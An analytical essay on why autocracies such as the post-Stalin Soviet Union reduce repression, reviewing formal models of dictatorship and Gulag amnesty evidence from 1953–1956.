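# Autocracies that relaxed repression once their rule felt secure

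## The claim that secure rulers repress less

Autocracies are states whose rulers do not have to win free elections to stay in office. Some kill and imprison opponents on a vast scale, others rarely do, and a single autocracy can become more or less violent over time. The Soviet Union became much less violent after Joseph Stalin died in 1953, as did China after Mao Zedong died in 1976 and Spain over the course of Francisco Franco's dictatorship (1939–1975). All three regimes still held a monopoly of power when the violence fell. The hereditary monarchies of the Persian Gulf are a different case, because they have relied on oil money more than on mass terror.

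One explanation, the instrumental view, is that rulers repress chiefly to keep power, and so repress less when their power is safe. Its supporters cite the four cases because the regimes stayed autocratic throughout. No voters could dismiss these governments, so pressure from voters cannot explain the change, and the rulers' growing safety becomes an obvious candidate. Some people have recently applied the view to artificial intelligence, expecting that a ruler whom AI had made impossible to remove would have little reason to be cruel.

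Repression here means killing, imprisoning, exiling, censoring or threatening people to control their political behaviour. This is close to the political scientist Christian Davenport's definition in *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), a review of the statistical research, and like his it excludes the ordinary policing of theft and violent crime. Relaxation means a lasting fall in repression under a regime that remains autocratic, so it is distinct from democratisation. In another article, *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Davenport calls state behaviour "pacified" when killing and political restrictions both decline, and "tamed" when killing declines but the restrictions stay. Most of what follows concerns regimes nearer to the tamed kind.

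### Why safety should matter

Most scholars of repression accept that governments repress to stay in power. Ritter (2014), in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, lists this among three common assumptions of the literature and builds a formal model on them. Davenport reviews an account of decision-making in which leaders weigh the benefits of coercion against its costs, consider their other means of control, and estimate the chance of success. The instrumental view adds that if the main benefit of arresting an opponent is a lower risk of losing power, a ruler who already runs almost no such risk gains little from the arrest, but still has to pay the police and put up with the resentment.

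The best evidence for this reasoning concerns rulers under threat. Davenport reports that every statistical investigation had found more repression where people challenged the government, across different periods, countries and measures, and he calls the pattern the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness". This does not show that repression fades once the threats are gone, because repression may be what removed them. *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* argues that governments that beat their challengers by force tend to keep governing by force, since dismantling the police state would encourage new challengers. On that account, a ruler can be safe and still be unable to relax repression. The instrumental view therefore works best for rulers whose safety rests on something besides repression, such as oil revenue, a foreign protector or a public that has come to accept them.

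Repression may also persist out of habit. In *The States Must Be Crazy*, Davenport and Loyle ask why governments keep repressing when four decades of research show no consistent effect on dissent, and look for an answer in official records of the US government's campaign against a Black nationalist organisation, the Republic of New Africa. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, a book on spells of repression between 1976 and 2006, describes repression as "sticky", meaning that it moves slowly and is unlikely to change unless something disturbs the ruling group. If that is right, security alone should often fail to reduce repression, and any relaxation may come years after rulers become secure.

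### Whose safety, and in whose judgement

"The regime felt secure" can mean several things. Svolik (2012) divides the threats dictators face into those from the masses they rule and those from the elites with whom they rule. Regime security is a low chance that the ruling group as a whole loses power. A ruler's security is a low chance that the individual at the top loses power, whether to rivals, revolt or foreign force. A regime can be secure when its ruler is not. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues, for example, removed him in 1964 without endangering Communist rule.

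Whom a ruler fears affects whom he represses. A leader who fears his colleagues has reason to purge the party even when there is no popular unrest, whereas a leadership that fears an uprising may treat its own members rather gently. Fear of insiders can also lead a ruler to repress outsiders. An article in Fortune (2026) about a book on dictators and their elites describes rulers who crack down on opposition groups to reassure powerful insiders, who would lose influence if outsiders entered the system and might otherwise stage a coup. Mexico's presidents are among the book's examples. In such a country, repression of the opposition is a sign of the ruler's weakness among insiders and may be a poor measure of the opposition's strength.

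A ruler acts on the danger he perceives, which may be greater or less than the danger he faces, and repression itself can distort his perception. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that dictators face a dilemma, because repression teaches people to hide their discontent and so makes the ruler less secure by depriving him of the information he needs to judge his own position. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts this argument into a formal model, in which heavy repression leaves the dictator's popularity unclear to the opposition as well as to the dictator. Historians usually find it easier to establish the actual danger (a defeated rival, an insurgency that ended) than the ruler's fear, for which they need minutes, diaries or candid speeches. If they instead infer from a release of prisoners that a ruler felt safe, the instrumental view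 becomes true by definition.

### Other explanations for the same events

At least five other accounts could explain why an autocracy became less violent:

- A new leader frees the old leader's victims and condemns his crimes, in order to win support and to discredit rivals who took part in them.
- Members of the elite agree to stop killing and jailing one another, because any of them could be next.
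- Repression costs too much in police, camps, lost labour and officials too scared to report bad news.
- Pressure from below or from abroad forces the ruler to make concessions.
- Officials stop believing in the ideological project that the violence served.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue the opposite of the instrumental view: leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and tighten their institutions when the danger comes from elites. They test this by estimating the risks of revolution and coup. Liberalising institutions is broader than releasing prisoners, but by the same logic a ruler might relax repression because he is afraid. Pressure from abroad has weaker support as an explanation. *The Death and Life of State Repression* finds no support for the usual foreign remedies (public shaming, international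 law, sanctions and military intervention). It assigns the crucial role to democratisation, which by definition did not happen where an autocracy only relaxed repression.

The bargain within the elite is harder to tell apart from security, since a leader may stop fearing his colleagues at the same time as they stop fearing him. Checking who benefits may help. If only party officials stop disappearing, while peasants, priests and students go to prison as before, the elite has protected itself and the regime has not relaxed much.

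Another difficulty is that rulers can often buy what they might otherwise extract by force. A *Journal of Politics* blog post, *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, describes autocrats who turn to repression when they can no longer afford public goods, patronage and payments to elites. Low repression may therefore reflect a ruler's wealth rather than security. Davenport similarly warns against "confusing replacement with reduction", because researchers who watch only for coercion can miss that a government has moved to persuasion or material rewards and still has the same control over people.

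### How to measure a relaxation

Most of the evidence on the four cases consists of counts of political prisoners, convictions for political offences and executions, along with the regulations on what editors may print. All of these can mislead. The number of prisoners includes people convicted in earlier years, so an amnesty (a release or a cut in sentences that leaves the convictions standing) can halve it within months while courts go on convicting at the old rate. Convictions follow current policy more closely, but only as long as prosecutors classify political cases as political. Execution counts can miss people the state kills without a trial or a record. A censorship law can stay on the books long after censors stop enforcing it, or disappear while editors go on censoring themselves.

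Measures of repression need not move together. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) compares political killings and censorship under the Brazilian military regime between 1964 and 1979. The regime hid the killings, and their full extent came out only through a truth commission that reported in 2014. It censored openly, and newspapers sometimes appeared with blank pages or with recipes in place of articles. The yearly number of killings and the share of submitted books that censors banned had a correlation of −0.45. This is only suggestive, because there are at most sixteen years of data and the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Still, censorship would have been a poor guide to the killings for anyone judging the regime at the time. In the paper's model, this can happen when repression becomes easier to hide. The government then shifts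 from open to secret methods and also represses more in total, so outsiders see a relaxation while repression is increasing.

Political scientists who compare many countries rely on two other kinds of data: event counts and expert-coded indices. Event counts are usually coded from news reports. Davenport notes that newspapers pass over incidents below a certain size and cover long ones less as they continue. The data also often cover only recent years. In the database that Titova and colleagues use, daily records for Russia begin in 2020. Among the indices, the Political Terror Scale turns annual human rights reports into scores, while Freedom House and the Varieties of Democracy project survey specialists, with the latter surveying more than 4,000. Expert judgement suits comparisons over long periods better than news does, but closed countries are hard to judge, and the standards change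 over time. If later observers count as repression what earlier ones ignored, a real relaxation will look smaller than it was.

### Few arrests, two meanings

A worse problem is that arrests can fall either because a government has become more tolerant or because people have become too afraid to act, and even accurate counts don't distinguish the two. Suppose countries A and B each arrested 5,000 people a year for political offences ten years ago, and each now arrests 100. In country A, 10,000 people a year sign critical petitions, go on strike or attend unauthorised meetings, and the police arrest one in a hundred. In country B, only 200 people a year do any of these things, because everyone remembers what happened to those who did so before, and the police arrest half of them.

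Ritter and Conrad explain in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that governments practise preventive repression, such as curfews, surveillance and the arrest of organisers, which stops opposition from forming. People who expect punishment also stay at home, so nobody observes either dissent or repression, even though the government would readily have used force. To get round this problem, Ritter and Conrad used rain, which keeps protesters indoors for reasons unrelated to the police. They combined daily rainfall data with records of protest and repression in African provinces (1990–2012) and American states (1974–1995).

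Ritter and Monroe (2024) fixed two data errors in their paper, in a correction under the same title, and reached the same conclusions. The corrected estimate of how strongly dissent raises repression is 0.271 for African democracies. For non-democracies, where they expect prevention to be routine, it is 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. This substantially qualifies Davenport's law. In an autocracy, visible repression may hardly track visible dissent, so a year with little of either is weak evidence of the ruler's intentions.

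The same doubt hangs over a finding that seems to favour the instrumental view. Some studies in Davenport's review found "more murder in the middle", with full autocracies less violent than regimes that mix autocratic and democratic features. Perhaps established autocrats are relaxed. Perhaps their subjects learned long ago not to try anything. (Later work, Davenport's own included, disputes the pattern and finds that only the most democratic systems repress less.)

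Titova and colleagues propose an index that counts silence as well as arrests:

R = 1 − Pr(activists organise) + Pr(activists organise and the regime represses them)

The index runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that 10,000 people in each of the invented countries would act if it were safe, and read the probabilities as shares of that number. Country A then scores 1 − 1 + 0.01 = 0.01, and country B scores 1 − 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.99. The gap is as large as it should be, but only if those 10,000 people exist in both countries. The index is based on the assumption that people with grievances are practically always present and would organise if repression cost them nothing. This assumption decides in advance whether fear or tolerance explains a lack of repression. A country with no activists because its people were content would score 1, the worst possible result.

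Historical evidence can sometimes help show whether people kept quiet out of fear. Relevant details include what happened to the first few people who tested the limits, whether the informers and the files remained, and what the public did when speaking suddenly became safer. If thousands speak out within months after repression eases slightly, they had probably been quiet because they were afraid.

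### What a supporting case must show

A case supports the claim only if the ruler first became secure, repression then fell, and repression rose again when the ruler lost that security.

Showing that a ruler became secure before relaxing repression requires evidence of security that is independent of the relaxation, such as a rival's defeat, a foreign guarantee or the end of an armed revolt. Ideally, there should also be some sign that the ruler understood that this made him safer. The evidence should make clear whether the leader or the whole ruling group had become safe. A relaxation that began during a succession struggle or mass protests supports the competing explanations.

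The fall in repression should appear in more than one measure, reach people outside the elite, and last. People who did speak or organise should also have run a smaller risk than before.

The return of repression under threat is evidence for the instrumental view because several rival explanations do not predict it. An official who has lost his faith has no particular reason to recover it when strikes break out, and a leader who built his reputation on disowning his predecessor's methods has some reason to avoid them. A crackdown alone is weak evidence, since threatened governments of nearly every kind crack down. It is stronger evidence when the same regime had earlier become secure and then relaxed. A regime that never lost its security cannot show whether repression would return under threat, so its history is compatible with the instrumental view but isn't much evidence for it.

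## What models of dictatorship predict for a secure ruler

A simple rule captures the reasoning behind the instrumental view. A ruler represses when

(p0 − p1) × L > c

Here p0 is the ruler's chance of losing power if he does not repress, p1 is his chance if he does, L is what he would lose, and c is the cost of repressing, in the same units as L. The rule is only an illustration and is much cruder than the published models.

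Suppose a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing power without repression and a 4 per cent chance with it, and that L is 100 and c is 4. Repression is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to him, which is more than c, so he represses. Some years later his main rivals are dead or reconciled, and the chances have fallen to 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Repression is now worth only 1, so he relaxes, as the instrumental view predicts. But if c then drops to 0.5, he goes back to repressing, even though he is exactly as safe as before, because 1 is more than 0.5. A safe ruler therefore relaxes only if the cost of repression is greater than the value of the risk it still removes.

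Under this rule, a ruler in danger will not repress if doing so barely reduces the danger. If he had a 50 per cent chance of falling and repression could only lower it to 48 per cent, repression would be worth 2 to him, and he would not use it at a cost of 4. A quiet country also does not prove that he can safely relax, because while he represses he sees only p1, the risk that remains under repression. He can learn p0, the risk without repression, for certain only by stopping, and that may deter him from ever trying.

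### Staying in office and wanting more power

The rule assumes that a ruler wants only to stay in office. Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, compared such a ruler, the "tinpot", with the "totalitarian", who wants as much power over the population as he can get. The tinpot spends as little as possible on keeping his office so that he can enjoy its benefits, such as palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts. Wintrobe's 1998 book, *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, treats the two types as ends of a scale. According to Caplan's (1999) review of the book, each dictator weighs power against personal consumption and divides his resources between repressing opponents and rewarding supporters. He pays supporters more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose something by being disloyal.

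If the economy improves and people become more loyal at any given level of repression, the tinpot can repress less and spend the savings on himself, because he already had enough power. The totalitarian had stopped increasing repression only because he would have lost more in loyalty than he gained in control. Greater loyalty raises the level of repression at which that happens, so he represses more.

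An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Let a dictator's power equal repression multiplied by loyalty, and let loyalty equal the public's goodwill minus repression. Goodwill starts at 10. A tinpot who needs 24 units of power can get them with repression of 4 and loyalty of 6. A totalitarian chooses repression of 5, which leaves loyalty of 5 and gives him 25 units, the most he can have. Growth then raises goodwill to 14. The tinpot can get his 24 units with repression of only 2, because loyalty is now 12, while the totalitarian raises repression to 7 and nearly doubles his power, to 49.

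A later article, *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (Wintrobe, 2001), extended the result to two more types. "Timocrats", who care about their subjects' welfare, respond to growth as tinpots do. "Tyrants", who rule with a lot of repression and little loyalty, respond as totalitarians do. If this is right, the instrumental view holds for only some dictators, because others treat the public's loyalty as an opportunity to control people more closely.

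Economic decline should have the opposite effects, with tinpots repressing more and totalitarians less. The historical evidence for this is weak. According to *Purge to succeed*, Times Higher Education's review of the book, Wintrobe holds that the Shah of Iran made a classic tinpot's error by relaxing repression as the economy worsened. The Shah did lose power, but he did the opposite of what the model predicts. If such behaviour counts as a mistake rather than as evidence against the model, the model is closer to advice for dictators than to a forecast of what they will do.

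Caplan disputes Wintrobe's reading of two larger cases. Wintrobe wrote that almost two decades of rising incomes in China had brought no relaxation at all. Caplan replies that Mao's successors sharply curtailed the horrors of the Cultural Revolution, and that the atrocities of the Great Leap Forward had been far worse still. Wintrobe also claimed that Soviet history supports his prediction that totalitarian regimes relax as economic conditions worsen. Caplan objects that this at best confuses the level of prosperity with its rate of growth. Soviet growth could slow while people were still getting richer. Caplan's point about China seems right to me only if the comparison starts in Mao's last years. From then on, repression fell while the economy grew, as Wintrobe's model predicts for a tinpot.

 

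A defender of Wintrobe could answer that China's leaders after Mao were no longer totalitarians, but this answer needs separate evidence of what those leaders wanted, such as their speeches or the aims of their campaigns. Otherwise, calling them non-totalitarian only restates that they relaxed repression.

### Why a dictator punishes people he knows may be innocent

In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) argue that a dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly punish innocent people. This could explain why many of Stalin's victims posed no danger to him, which some writers have attributed to madness. A longer working version from 2007, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, sets out the mechanism in full.

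A share α of the population are enemies of the regime. If they make up more than a share θ, they can overthrow it. The dictator's security is θ, which depends on his hold over the army, the police and political decisions. The more secure he is, the more enemies he can leave alone. His secret police label every citizen as an enemy or as harmless, and each label is correct with probability ρ, which is above one half. He cannot tell which labels are wrong. He therefore kills, imprisons or exiles people from the list of supposed enemies until the real ones make up no more than θ of those who remain. The share of the population he has to remove is

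m = (α − θ) / (q − θ), where q = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

and q is the proportion of people on the list who really are enemies.

Take a country of 1,000 people, 100 of them enemies. If the police are right 90 per cent of the time, they correctly list 90 enemies, but they also list 90 of the 900 harmless people, so half the list is innocent. If they are right only 70 per cent of the time, the list holds 70 enemies and 270 innocents. The formula then gives these results:

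| Share of enemies the dictator can tolerate | Accuracy of the police | People removed | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 111 | 56 |
| 5% | 70% | 321 | 255 |
| 8% | 90% | 48 | 24 |
| 8% | 70% | 159 | 126 |
| 10% or more | either | 0 | 0 |

In the model, a more secure dictator removes fewer people for any given quality of police work, and one who can tolerate all 100 enemies removes nobody, which is consistent with the instrumental view. But a fairly secure dictator with poor information removes 159 people, more than the 111 removed by a less secure dictator with good information.

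In the full model, the dictator first chooses between repressing and holding elections, and accurate police make repression more attractive. Better information therefore spares innocent people under a regime that would repress anyway, but it also gives the regime less reason to give up repression.

### Stalin's three campaigns

Gregory and colleagues compare the model with secret police records of three campaigns. "Dekulakization", which began in 1930, targeted better-off peasants, or kulaks. The "mass operations" of 1937–38 targeted supposed political enemies throughout the country, and the "national operations", which began in 1937, targeted ethnic minorities such as Poles and Germans.

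| Campaign | Initial limit on executions and prison terms | Actual number | Executions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekulakization, January–May 1930 | 60,000 | 65,000 | 18,000 |
| Mass operations, 1937–38 | 269,000 | 672,000 | 353,000 |
| National operations, 1937–38 | none | 344,000 | 247,000 |

The figures for dekulakization leave out deportations, which affected hundreds of thousands of families.

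The evidence on information fits the model fairly well. In 1930 local officials could recognise a kulak by his land and livestock. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, complained when officials seized middling peasants by mistake, and the secret police checked tax documents when people appealed. In 1937 the orders named vague groups such as "socially dangerous elements", and the police tortured prisoners into naming friends and acquaintances. Stalin told citizens to report their suspicions even if they were right only 5 per cent of the time.

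The paper also compares arrests with punishments. The police executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested in 1930 and 85 per cent in 1937. The model predicts that this share rises when information is worse, which fits the direction of the change, but it cannot produce the 1937 figure. It assumes that arrests are random, that fewer than half of all citizens are enemies and that the police are right more often than wrong, and under those assumptions the share always stays below 50 per cent.

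Stalin's security is harder to reconcile with the model. Gregory and colleagues judge that he was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, when the Politburo still occasionally overruled him. Yet the mass operations led to about ten times as many executions and prison terms as the first months of dekulakization. They argue that Stalin saw many more enemies in 1937 and had worse information about them, which outweighed his greater security. But they infer how many enemies he saw partly from the size of the quotas, which is close to what they are trying to explain. Elsewhere in the paper, they also describe 1937 as a time of high insecurity. Because they have only three campaigns from one country, they claim only that the record is consistent with the model, and even that claim depends on these judgements.

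*The Dictator and Defense*, by the economic historian Harrison, helps explain how Stalin could be both secure and insecure. Stalin had beaten his rivals in the party, but he feared that a foreign attack would set off a revolt at home. Some of the evidence for this fear predates the terror. In 1927 Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state, warned the Politburo that many peasants would not defend Soviet power with any enthusiasm, and secret police reports from 1936 quoted people who hoped to help Germany and Japan in a war. The warning and the reports are better evidence of insecurity than the quotas, although the reports came from police whose job was to find enemies. Harrison argues that Stalin could increase repression faster than he could build up the army, so he met sudden foreign threats with more repression.

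The national operations fit the model only if one accepts Stalin's definition of an enemy. Gregory and colleagues rate the information in this campaign as extremely good because passports recorded nationality, but knowing that someone was Polish did not show whether he would spy for Poland. The police also sometimes arrested people of the wrong nationality. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people they arrested in the operation against Germans were German.

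The model also leaves out the enemies that repression can create. By 1937, the opponents Stalin feared included peasants who had returned embittered from the camps and exile he had sent them to a few years earlier.

### How past violence can make relaxation dangerous

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model how repression changes a dictator's future. Leaders and challengers repeatedly fight for power, and the winner decides whether to kill the loser. Killing him makes the next period safer, because a surviving loser can try again, while a new challenger appears only some of the time. But it also gives the winner a lasting reputation as a killer. If he loses any later struggle, his successor will be afraid to spare him, because a known killer who returned to power would probably kill again.

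After that he gains nothing by showing mercy, because his reputation cannot recover and each further killing still offers some safety. In the rule at the start of this section, past violence raises L. The ruler whose chance of losing power was 2 per cent without repression and 1 per cent with it relaxed when L was 100 and c was 4. If losing power would now mean death, and L is 500, repression is worth 5 to him, which is more than c, so he continues.

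Higher stakes also affect whom a leader employs. A competent adviser can tell when the leader is vulnerable, and so knows when betrayal would be to his advantage, while a less competent one is never sure and tends to stay loyal. A leader who expects to die if he loses power therefore prefers mediocre advisers. Their worse advice leads him to make more serious mistakes, so repression can make him less safe in the long run.

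Leaders' expectations of one another matter as much as their safety. If everyone expects the winner to kill the loser whatever the loser has done, nobody benefits from a clean record, so a repressive equilibrium (a pattern that no leader gains by breaking alone) is always possible. Under some conditions a peaceful equilibrium is also possible, in which leaders spare their rivals because they expect to be spared. This equilibrium is a formal version of the bargain within the elite. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once. The worse the fate of a repressed leader, the easier it is to sustain the peaceful equilibrium, because a leader with a clean record has more to lose by spoiling it, though the same threat does not restrain a leader who has already killed.

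The model therefore gives little reason to expect that a violent ruler will become merciful once he feels secure. He may have quiet years when no challenger appears, but he will kill the next one he defeats. A lasting change is more likely when he dies and someone without his record takes over. Applying this to the Soviet Union or China takes some care, because new leaders in the model start with clean records, while Stalin's and Mao's successors had served under them. The model also covers only the killing of defeated rivals, not the treatment of ordinary people.

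*Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* allows more room for a ruler to change. In this model, the more wrongs a dictator has committed, the more he gains from repressing now. Rulers can settle at either a low or a high level of repression, and the paper contrasts Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, who became much worse, with Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who improved. The possibility of improvement matters for Spain, where repression fell during Franco's lifetime. Egorov and Sonin note that Franco appointed competent economic reformers in 1957–59, after a drastic fall in repression. This fits the link they draw between repression and bad advisers, but their model does not easily explain why a ruler with Franco's record relaxed repression in the first place.

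### Motives and diverging predictions

All these models treat repression as a means to office, wealth, power or survival. Gregory and colleagues also accept the dictator's own view of who threatens him. A ruler who sees enemies everywhere then counts as threatened however strong his army is, which makes it hard to find a case in which a secure ruler went on killing.

In their model, ideology affects repression indirectly, through the opposition it provokes. The Bolsheviks' programme was so far from what most people wanted that it made enemies, and the party would not change it to win support. A leadership that gave up such a programme would have fewer enemies and less need to repress, even if its control of the army and police stayed the same. Outsiders could then think the regime had relaxed because it had become stronger.

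Some rulers may also value persecution for its own sake. Caplan argues that people often act in politics to express their beliefs and hatreds rather than to gain anything, and that this is probably true in dictatorships too. In the threshold rule, such a ruler has a negative c, because his satisfaction from repressing outweighs its drawbacks, so he would repress even if he had no chance of losing power.

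The models also differ on when repression should ease. If security is the cause, repression should fall after a ruler defeats his rivals or ends a foreign threat, while he is still in office. Wintrobe's model predicts that a totalitarian ruler will relax repression when the economy does badly and tighten it when the economy recovers. Egorov and Sonin's model predicts relaxation when the leader changes. These possibilities are rarely easy to separate in historical cases, because a dictator's death can bring in a successor who is responsible for fewer killings, wants less power and inherits a weak economy.

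## The Soviet Union after Stalin, 1953–1964

Stalin died on 5 March 1953 and left no agreed successor. Georgy Malenkov became head of the government. Lavrenty Beria, who had headed the secret police from 1938 to 1945, became Malenkov's deputy and took charge of an enlarged interior ministry that controlled both the ordinary and the secret police. Nikita Khrushchev, a party secretary, at first looked weaker than either. By the summer of 1957 he had defeated both, and the government had released most of Stalin's prisoners. Many of the releases came before Khrushchev's victory, which is hard to explain if they followed from his security in power.

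### The amnesty of March 1953

Beria acted first. Within weeks he closed the political cases that the police had been preparing when Stalin died, including the "doctors' plot", in which they had accused Kremlin physicians of murdering Soviet leaders. On 26 March he sent his colleagues a draft amnesty, and the newspapers printed the decree the next day. Tikhonov, in *The End of the Gulag*, counts 1.5 million prisoners released over the next three months, about 60 per cent of the inmates of the Gulag (the network of labour camps, colonies and prisons).

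Other counts are lower. *"Arbeit Macht Frei" Soviet Style*, a chapter on what Stalin's successors did with the camps, gives "more than a million" out of two and a half million, and some estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.35 million. The counts may differ partly because some reflect the plan and others the result. Beria's draft provided for about a million releases, but it also halved the sentences of those who stayed, so some of them would have finished their terms within weeks. Elie (2019) writes in *Les revenants* that Beria aimed to halve the prison population. Most counts suggest that he achieved roughly that or more.

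According to von Geldern's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG*, the amnesty decree freed anyone with a sentence of up to five years. It also freed people serving any term for economic or military crimes, as well as pregnant women, mothers of young children, minors, older prisoners and the incurably ill. Most political prisoners had much longer sentences and stayed in the camps. Thieves made up about 61 per cent of those released. Stalin's courts had punished theft savagely, but jailing thieves is mostly not repression in the sense used here, so the amnesty reduced the camp population far more than it reduced repression. Von Geldern adds that Russian governments had traditionally granted amnesties when a tsar died or a war ended, so the decree was less of a break with the past than its size suggests.

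### The exile plan of 1951

Three weeks was very little time to plan the release of more than a million people from camps across the country. Tikhonov argues that the interior ministry already had a plan, which he traces through the Gulag's archives. In 1949 V. V. Chernyshev, a deputy minister, proposed a pilot scheme in the Pechora region of northern Russia. Prisoners who had served five years would leave the camps and become "special resettlers". They could build houses and send for their families, but would have to work in the local coalfield for the rest of their sentences. The ministry never carried out the scheme.

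In June 1951 another deputy minister, S. S. Mamulov, a member of Beria's inner circle, proposed something similar for about 1.8 million people, nearly three quarters of all prisoners. They would live in exile in remote regions and work on the ministry's industrial and building projects for reduced wages. Only the most hardened criminals would remain in the camps. The state would save 8 billion roubles a year on the upkeep of prisoners, and guards could concentrate on the people most likely to escape. Tikhonov finds no moral motive in these proposals.

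On 19 June 1951 the ministry's leaders rejected Mamulov's proposal to grant exile to everyone convicted under certain articles of the penal code. I. Dolgikh, the head of the Gulag, gave the reasons in a memo to the minister. Enterprises that used convict labour would need a radical reorganisation, which would seriously damage the economy, and the new system would require heavy investment. Many repeat offenders would go free. The government would also have to revise the entire penal code, which since the war had concentrated on crimes against property. Dolgikh wanted to keep exile as a reward for hard work and good behaviour.

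Tikhonov compares the offences of the people on Mamulov's list with those of the people whom the government released two years later. The largest categories were these:

| Offence | 1951 exile plan | 1953 amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of public property | 35% | 33% |
| Theft of personal property | 24% | 24% |
| Official and economic crimes | 7% | 8% |
| Hooliganism | 5% | 7% |
| Profiteering | 4% | 5% |
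| Theft of socialist property (1932 law) | 4% | 4% |
| Total number of people | 1.8 million | 1.5 million |

He concludes that the amnesty followed Mamulov's plan. The match in proportions is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two schemes that selected minor offenders from the same camps two years apart would produce similar proportions. The rules also differed, since Mamulov selected people by the article under which they had been convicted, while the 1953 decree also considered sentence length, age, health and motherhood. The speed of the releases is better evidence that officials had prepared something in advance.

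### What the camps cost

Throughout the Gulag's files, officials complained that the camps cost more than they produced and turned young petty offenders into professional criminals. Tikhonov therefore attributes the amnesty mainly to the interior ministry's interests. He thinks the ministry had wanted such a reform for years and used Stalin's death as an excuse. His own documents do not entirely support this, since the head of the Gulag had opposed the change in 1951, partly because he thought the economy needed the camps' labour.

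Cost also does not easily explain why the change came in 1953. Officials knew in 1951 how much the camps cost, and nothing suggests that the cost rose sharply in the next two years. In the threshold rule, c was already high while Stalin lived, and he kept paying it. Cost may explain why his successors wanted smaller camps, but his death allowed them to act.

The Soviet leaders' later behaviour also raises doubts about how much the waste of forced labour concerned them. Gulag History's online exhibit *Dissidents* describes them as convinced that forced labour was inefficient. Yet *Khrushchev's Gulag* finds that giant camps in remote regions remained an important part of the system until at least 1964, that the camps still had to make a profit, and that economic and political leaders were reluctant to give up forced labour. If waste had been the main reason for the releases, they would probably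 have changed the system more thoroughly.

### Beria's arrest and the camp revolts

On 26 June 1953, three months after the amnesty, Beria's colleagues had him arrested. Khrushchev accused him of releasing criminals so that he could use them to make himself dictator. Tikhonov finds this absurd, since a man who controlled the secret police had more direct ways of dealing with his rivals. Beria was shot in December. In Tikhonov's account, he was the last major political figure whom the Soviet state put to death, although some of his associates were still being executed in the mid-1950s. Mamulov, who wrote the exile plan, spent fifteen years in prison.

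Beria's part in the relaxation does little to support the instrumental view. He was far from secure, as his arrest showed, and he may well have promoted the amnesty because he was in danger. His colleagues feared him more than they feared anyone else in the leadership, so he had good reason to look like a reformer.

The amnesty left more than a million political prisoners, nationalists and hardened criminals in the camps. Graziosi (1992), in *The great strikes of 1953 on Soviet labor camps*, reviews participants' accounts of strikes at Norilsk, Vorkuta and Karaganda in the summer of 1953. At Vorkuta the authorities waited about two weeks, then put down the strike by force, killing 57 prisoners. Prisoners also revolted at the Steplag camps in 1954 and in Kolyma in 1955. Von Geldern links the unrest to Beria's fall, which led prisoners to expect more releases. The prisoners were almost certainly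 discontented before Stalin died, so fear had probably kept them quiet until then.

The revolts may have helped bring about the next releases. Gulag History lists them among the reasons the leadership reduced the camps further, and the dates fit. In May 1954 the party set up a commission to investigate how the police had extracted confessions, and several thousand political prisoners went free as a result. Many of them had to live in exile in remote parts of the country. If the revolts did influence the leadership, it relaxed repression partly because its prisoners had become harder to control.

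### The 1956 speech and the release of political prisoners

In February 1956 Khrushchev described Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the Twentieth Party Congress. He had already pushed Malenkov out of the premiership, but Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich still sat on the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. Khrushchev had taken part in the terror himself, but all three had been closer to Stalin during the worst of it, so the speech damaged them more and helped him in the leadership contest. He focused on the loyal party officials Stalin had killed and defended the collectivisation of agriculture, which had killed or uprooted millions of peasants. The speech also reassured officials that the party would stop killing its own members.

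The releases that followed went well beyond party officials. Khrushchev sent commissions to the camps to review cases on the spot. Elie (2007), in *Impossible Rehabilitation*, notes that most of the political prisoners still in custody had been convicted of "nationalism" or "treason" during the war, and that commission members could not agree on what to do with them. The commissions released many prisoners but granted very few of them rehabilitation, the official reversal of a conviction. How many people regained their freedom under Khrushchev is uncertain. The Nation's *'Zek' Freedom Brings Back Memories of Stalin's Russia* puts the total at 4 to 5 million. This is far more than the camps held in 1953, so the figure must include people in exile, people sentenced later, or both.

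Former prisoners without rehabilitation remained under suspicion. Niglas (2020), in *The Great Review*, found that the authorities annulled fewer than 10 per cent of the deportations from Estonia that officials had ordered without a court. Returning Estonians needed a permit to enter Estonia and could not go back to homes in Tallinn or other large towns. They could also lose jobs or be denied permission to travel abroad because of their records. Niglas attributes the refusals partly to ideology and partly to money, because anyone whose deportation the state annulled could claim compensation for confiscated property.

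### Serov's defence of the camps

After the speech, Khrushchev asked the interior ministry and the KGB, the security police founded in 1954, what to do with the remaining camps. The ministry wanted to replace them with ordinary prisons and to stop using convicts in mining, forestry and construction. Ivan Serov, the head of the KGB, attacked this plan in a memo of 10 May 1956 to Leonid Brezhnev at the party's Central Committee. Serov argued that forced labour was good for prisoners, which is why *"Arbeit Macht Frei" Soviet Style* takes its title from the slogan over the gates of Nazi camps.

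Serov pointed out that prisons built for 104,000 people already held 152,000, and that closing the camps would add about 554,000 more, including 113,000 "counter-revolutionaries". These prisoners would sit idle at the state's expense. He also warned that men gathered in special prisons as beyond redemption would lose hope and might rebel. He wanted to abolish the work credits that shortened productive prisoners' sentences, because strong workers could earn early release without having reformed.

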